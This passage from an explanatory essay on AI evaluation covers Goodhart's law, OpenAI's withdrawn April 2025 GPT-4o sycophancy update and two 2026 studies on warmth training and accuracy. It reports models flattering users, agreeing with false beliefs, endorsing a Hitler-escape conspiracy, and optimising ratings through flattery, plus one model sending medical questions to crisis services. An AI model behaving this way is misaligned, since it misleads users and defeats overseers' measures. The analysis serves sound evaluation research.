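These cases may be unrepresentative, because disappointing systems attract more attention than ones that work as expected. This is a fair objection to PeopleLens and the news classifier, whose developers described them to argue for broader evaluation. It is a weaker objection to the Amsterdam case, since Lighthouse asked for the city's records in January 2023, before the pilot, and pursued the story because the city had taken unusual care to be fair. In New York, selection probably makes the results look better than they are, because employers with bad ratios have a reason not to publish them.

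Some measurements do hold up in use. The hospital algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, as its developer intended, and COMPAS looked even-handed by Northpointe's preferred measures both in an early study and in Broward County. Critics objected to harms that those measures didn't cover. A buyer who checked only whether the test results carried over would have been satisfied with either system.

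Test data that resemble real use should make a score more dependable, as they did for the retrained news classifier, but they don't guarantee that the score will hold. Amsterdam tested its model on real applications from its own residents, and the direction of the bias still reversed in the pilot. A few cases can't show how often scores hold. Researchers could estimate that by choosing a set of systems before release, as Lighthouse did with one, and following them all whether or not they fail.

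## What happens when a value's score becomes a training target?

A score can also become unreliable because developers start training for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The effect can be much stronger with a language model than when teachers teach to the test, because training repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores highest.

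### A rating that rises while the help disappears

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious mistake in its costs. Users rate the possible replies, and each rating is the sum of how much the reply helps and how much it flatters.

| Reply | Help | Flattery | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the mistake and shows how to fix it | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Mentions that the costs look low | 4 | 1 | 5 |
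| Gives general advice about business plans | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the model only ever writes the first three kinds of reply, the rating ranks them correctly, and an evaluator would find a perfect correlation between rating and help. But training the model to maximize the rating eventually produces the fourth reply. The best rating then rises from 7 to 9 while the help falls from 6 to zero. The rating was a good measure of help only while flattery stayed constant, and training on the rating caused flattery to increase.

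### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

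OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's responses and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals rate qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

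Before release, the model did well on standard sets of questions, including some about its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for the model already discouraged it.

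The A/B test was also a weak check because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please users would likely pass.

OpenAI published no figures and changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the case can't show how much of the fault came from the feedback buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which makes the case good evidence that a full set of release tests can miss a serious fault. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

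### Five models trained to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained models to write more warmly and measured the effect on their accuracy. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. They trained on examples of warm writing rather than using a warmth score as a reward, so the study addresses a question closely related to Goodhart's law, whether pushing a model towards one value damages another.

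Researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five finished models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the result, which means they trained them further on this small set of examples. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

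The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of how sharply the original and warm versions of a model could differ. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and added that declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

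Each model answered questions from four sets in its own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Warm models made more errors on all four.

| Question set | What it tests | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

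After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This was a large change, since the original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the set. A model that had missed 12 questions in 100 would now miss about 19.

They also added a sentence about the user to each question. Some sentences expressed an emotion, some described the user's relationship with the model, and others raised or lowered the stakes. In a separate test of sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

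| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so most of the emotional effect comes from sadness. This is a concern for anyone building a warm chatbot for people in distress.

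The article's summary and Oxford's press release give a larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points. The article doesn't show how this range was calculated. The average increase for plain questions, 7.43 points, is a better measure of the usual effect of warmth in this experiment, and even the averages for sad or mistaken users are only about 12. An increase of 30 points must come from particular combinations of model, question set and added sentence. The published charts fit this explanation. GPT-4o's increases, averaged over the question sets, stayed below 10 points in every condition, while Qwen-32b's went above 20 in some.

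Standard capability tests would have revealed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

### The cold control

Fine-tuning on any examples can damage a model, so for comparison Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

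Warm replies were also shorter, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, also lowered accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

The cold control suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations probably doesn't have to cause errors. It doesn't quite isolate warmth, because a cold rewrite changes the tone too. Training a model to be direct and concise may make it better at answering factual questions, which could offset some general damage from fine-tuning. A control that left the tone unchanged would avoid this problem.

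### The reply: blame the fine-tuning

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They suspected that the main cause was distribution shift, in which a model gets worse at tasks unlike its latest training data. Conversations that people share from ChatGPT often run to many turns, whereas in most tests the model answers a single factual question.

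They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three versions. One kept the original replies. Another made every reply warm, using the instructions from the earlier study. The third matched the tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on every version. The table gives the average change across the three models, calculated from their published scores.

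| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 points | −6 | −5 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −13 | −8 | −6 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −3 | +5 | +20 |

On the first three tests, which both papers used in some form, training on the original replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones. A researcher who had compared the warm models only with the untrained ones would have attributed the whole decline to warmth. The honesty test checks whether a model pushed to argue for a falsehood contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Its averages combine very different results, as warm training lowered the score by 8 points on Llama and 11 on DeepSeek but raised it by 34 on Qwen3.

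Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. Most of the losses shrank, though uniform warmth still did badly on honesty. The improvement is not very surprising, because many of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets, so the models had practised on similar questions.

| Model | Honesty before | After uniform warmth | After matched tone |
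|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Llama's score fell by 0.23 with uniform warmth and by 0.08 with matched tone. The test has only 125 questions, so the difference between the two versions could be chance on DeepSeek, but it is probably real on Llama and Qwen3. The experiment had no version with an unchanged tone, so we can't separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in the 0.23 drop. But both versions used the same user messages, so the 0.15 gap between them must come from the replies. Those replies may differ in more than tone, because a firm reply to a mistaken user also corrects the mistake, which a warm one may let pass.

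Matching the tone also had drawbacks. Llama's score for writing code fell by 11 points with matched tone but rose by 7 with uniform warmth.

Another of their results is hard to explain by fine-tuning. They ran the same tests on models that had not been fine-tuned, varying the instructions. These are some of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where a model judge rated empathy from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Empathy | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical reasoning |
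|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be direct and avoid emotional language | 3.47 | 74% | 55% | 43% |
| Be warm, like a closest friend | 4.67 | 58% | 43% | 22% |
| Put accuracy first and warmth second | 3.78 | 80% | 59% | 47% |

No training took place here, so distribution shift from training can't explain the losses in the second row. But the same warm instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA score by only about one point. Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the effect of warmth depends on the model and the task. Their figures don't support the stronger claim in their title, that empathy is not to blame.

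### What would settle the dispute

The two papers differ in more than their controls.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned | Five, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | Three, of about 8 billion parameters each |
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Learning rate for open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Control | Cold replies, on the three largest models | Original replies, on all three models |
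| Answers to TruthfulQA and MedQA | Free text | Multiple choice |
| Sycophancy test | Agreeing with a wrong fact | Agreeing with an opinion |

No model has been tested with both controls. The cold control covered models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the original-reply control covered only small ones, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Llama-8b was also the only model in the earlier study to lose general ability. The second team used about five times as many passes through a conversation and twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which may have caused extra damage regardless of tone.

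The multiple-choice format may also hide the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found in free text, because a model that can only pick an option has little room to soften a correction. The second sycophancy test could hardly show an increase in sycophancy, because untrained Llama already sided with the user on 96% of the test's questions about philosophy, language research and politics.

A tone-neutral control separates the loss from fine-tuning from the loss from warmth. The first is the original model's score minus the neutral model's, and the second is the neutral model's score minus the warm model's. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on TriviaQA before fine-tuning, 64% after fine-tuning on the original replies, and 60% after fine-tuning on the warm ones, so fine-tuning lowered its score by 2 points and warmth by another 4. On TruthfulQA, the same model lost 9 points to fine-tuning and none to warmth.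 DeepSeek's TriviaQA score fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies but only to 44% with the warm ones, so by this calculation warmth raised its score by 9 points. One possible reason is that a newer model had rewritten the warm replies and improved them in other ways.

To test whether distribution shift or warmth is the main cause of the lost accuracy, an experiment would fine-tune the same small and large models on the original replies and on warm, cold and neutral rewrites by a single model. The rewrites should be equally long and the training settings identical, with several runs of each to show how much the scores vary by chance. The models would then answer questions in free text, with and without a sad remark or a mistaken belief from the user. If distribution shift is the main cause, the neutral models should lose about as much accuracy as the warm ones. If warmth is the main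 cause, the neutral models should be about as accurate as those trained on the original replies, and the warm ones should fall furthest behind when the user is sad.

The existing figures are consistent with both fine-tuning and warmth contributing to the damage, with fine-tuning contributing more in small models and warmth more when a user is sad or mistaken.

### Rewarding an empathy score directly

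Neither of the main experiments used a score as the reward, but Shi and colleagues did in a smaller one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a model judge rating each response for three aspects of empathy. The reward also included a penalty for very long responses and a smaller term for general quality. For the quality term, the judge had to assess accuracy without a reference answer.

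After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on a separate set of counselling questions had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score had fallen from 35% to 29%, and its honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20. Its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change. The rewarded quality improved and some unrewarded ones got worse, as Goodhart's law would predict, but this was one run on one small model. It also lacked a control with a different reward, the same weakness its authors found in the earlier study.

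### Testing values that developers train for

Developers will keep training models for values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, groups the company's rules for its models under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect human agency and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet these targets. OpenAI also uses the new rules to criticise a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is a fair description of the GPT-4o update.

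Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict. Care and honesty can conflict, for example, when a grieving user has a fact wrong. Evaluators should therefore report scores for several values together, from the same version of a model. A buyer who saw only the empathy column for Llama would choose the warm instruction, which halved the model's score for medical reasoning. With all four columns, the same buyer would probably choose the instruction that puts accuracy first.

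Evaluators also need some measures that developers keep out of training, and these should differ in kind from the training signal. New questions marked by the judge used in training, or more clicks on the same buttons, would miss the same problems. The warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track training is a plausible measure that could fail badly as a target. It compares how likely a text is after words such as "my friend said" with how likely it is after words such as "the stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that it gave "Just OK." a higher score (0.187) than a reply that expressed sympathy and offered to listen (0.091). Ibrahim and colleagues also had human ratings, but a developer who rewarded this score directly might train a chatbot to give very curt replies.

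A measure can become less reliable even when it is kept out of training. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best sycophancy score, that score has become a target, though a weaker one than a score used in training. It helps to replace some of the questions from time to time and to check the score against what happens to users over a longer period.

Finally, evaluators should put factual questions in emotional contexts, because people who need support also ask about medicines and money. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions and tested six models, two untrained and four versions of them trained on the smaller set. The remarks raised honesty in all six but lowered medical reasoning in five. Untrained Llama sometimes answered a medical question by referring the user to crisis services. Llama got 42% of the medical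 reasoning questions right when the remark came before the question, close to its usual 43%, but only 17% when it came after.
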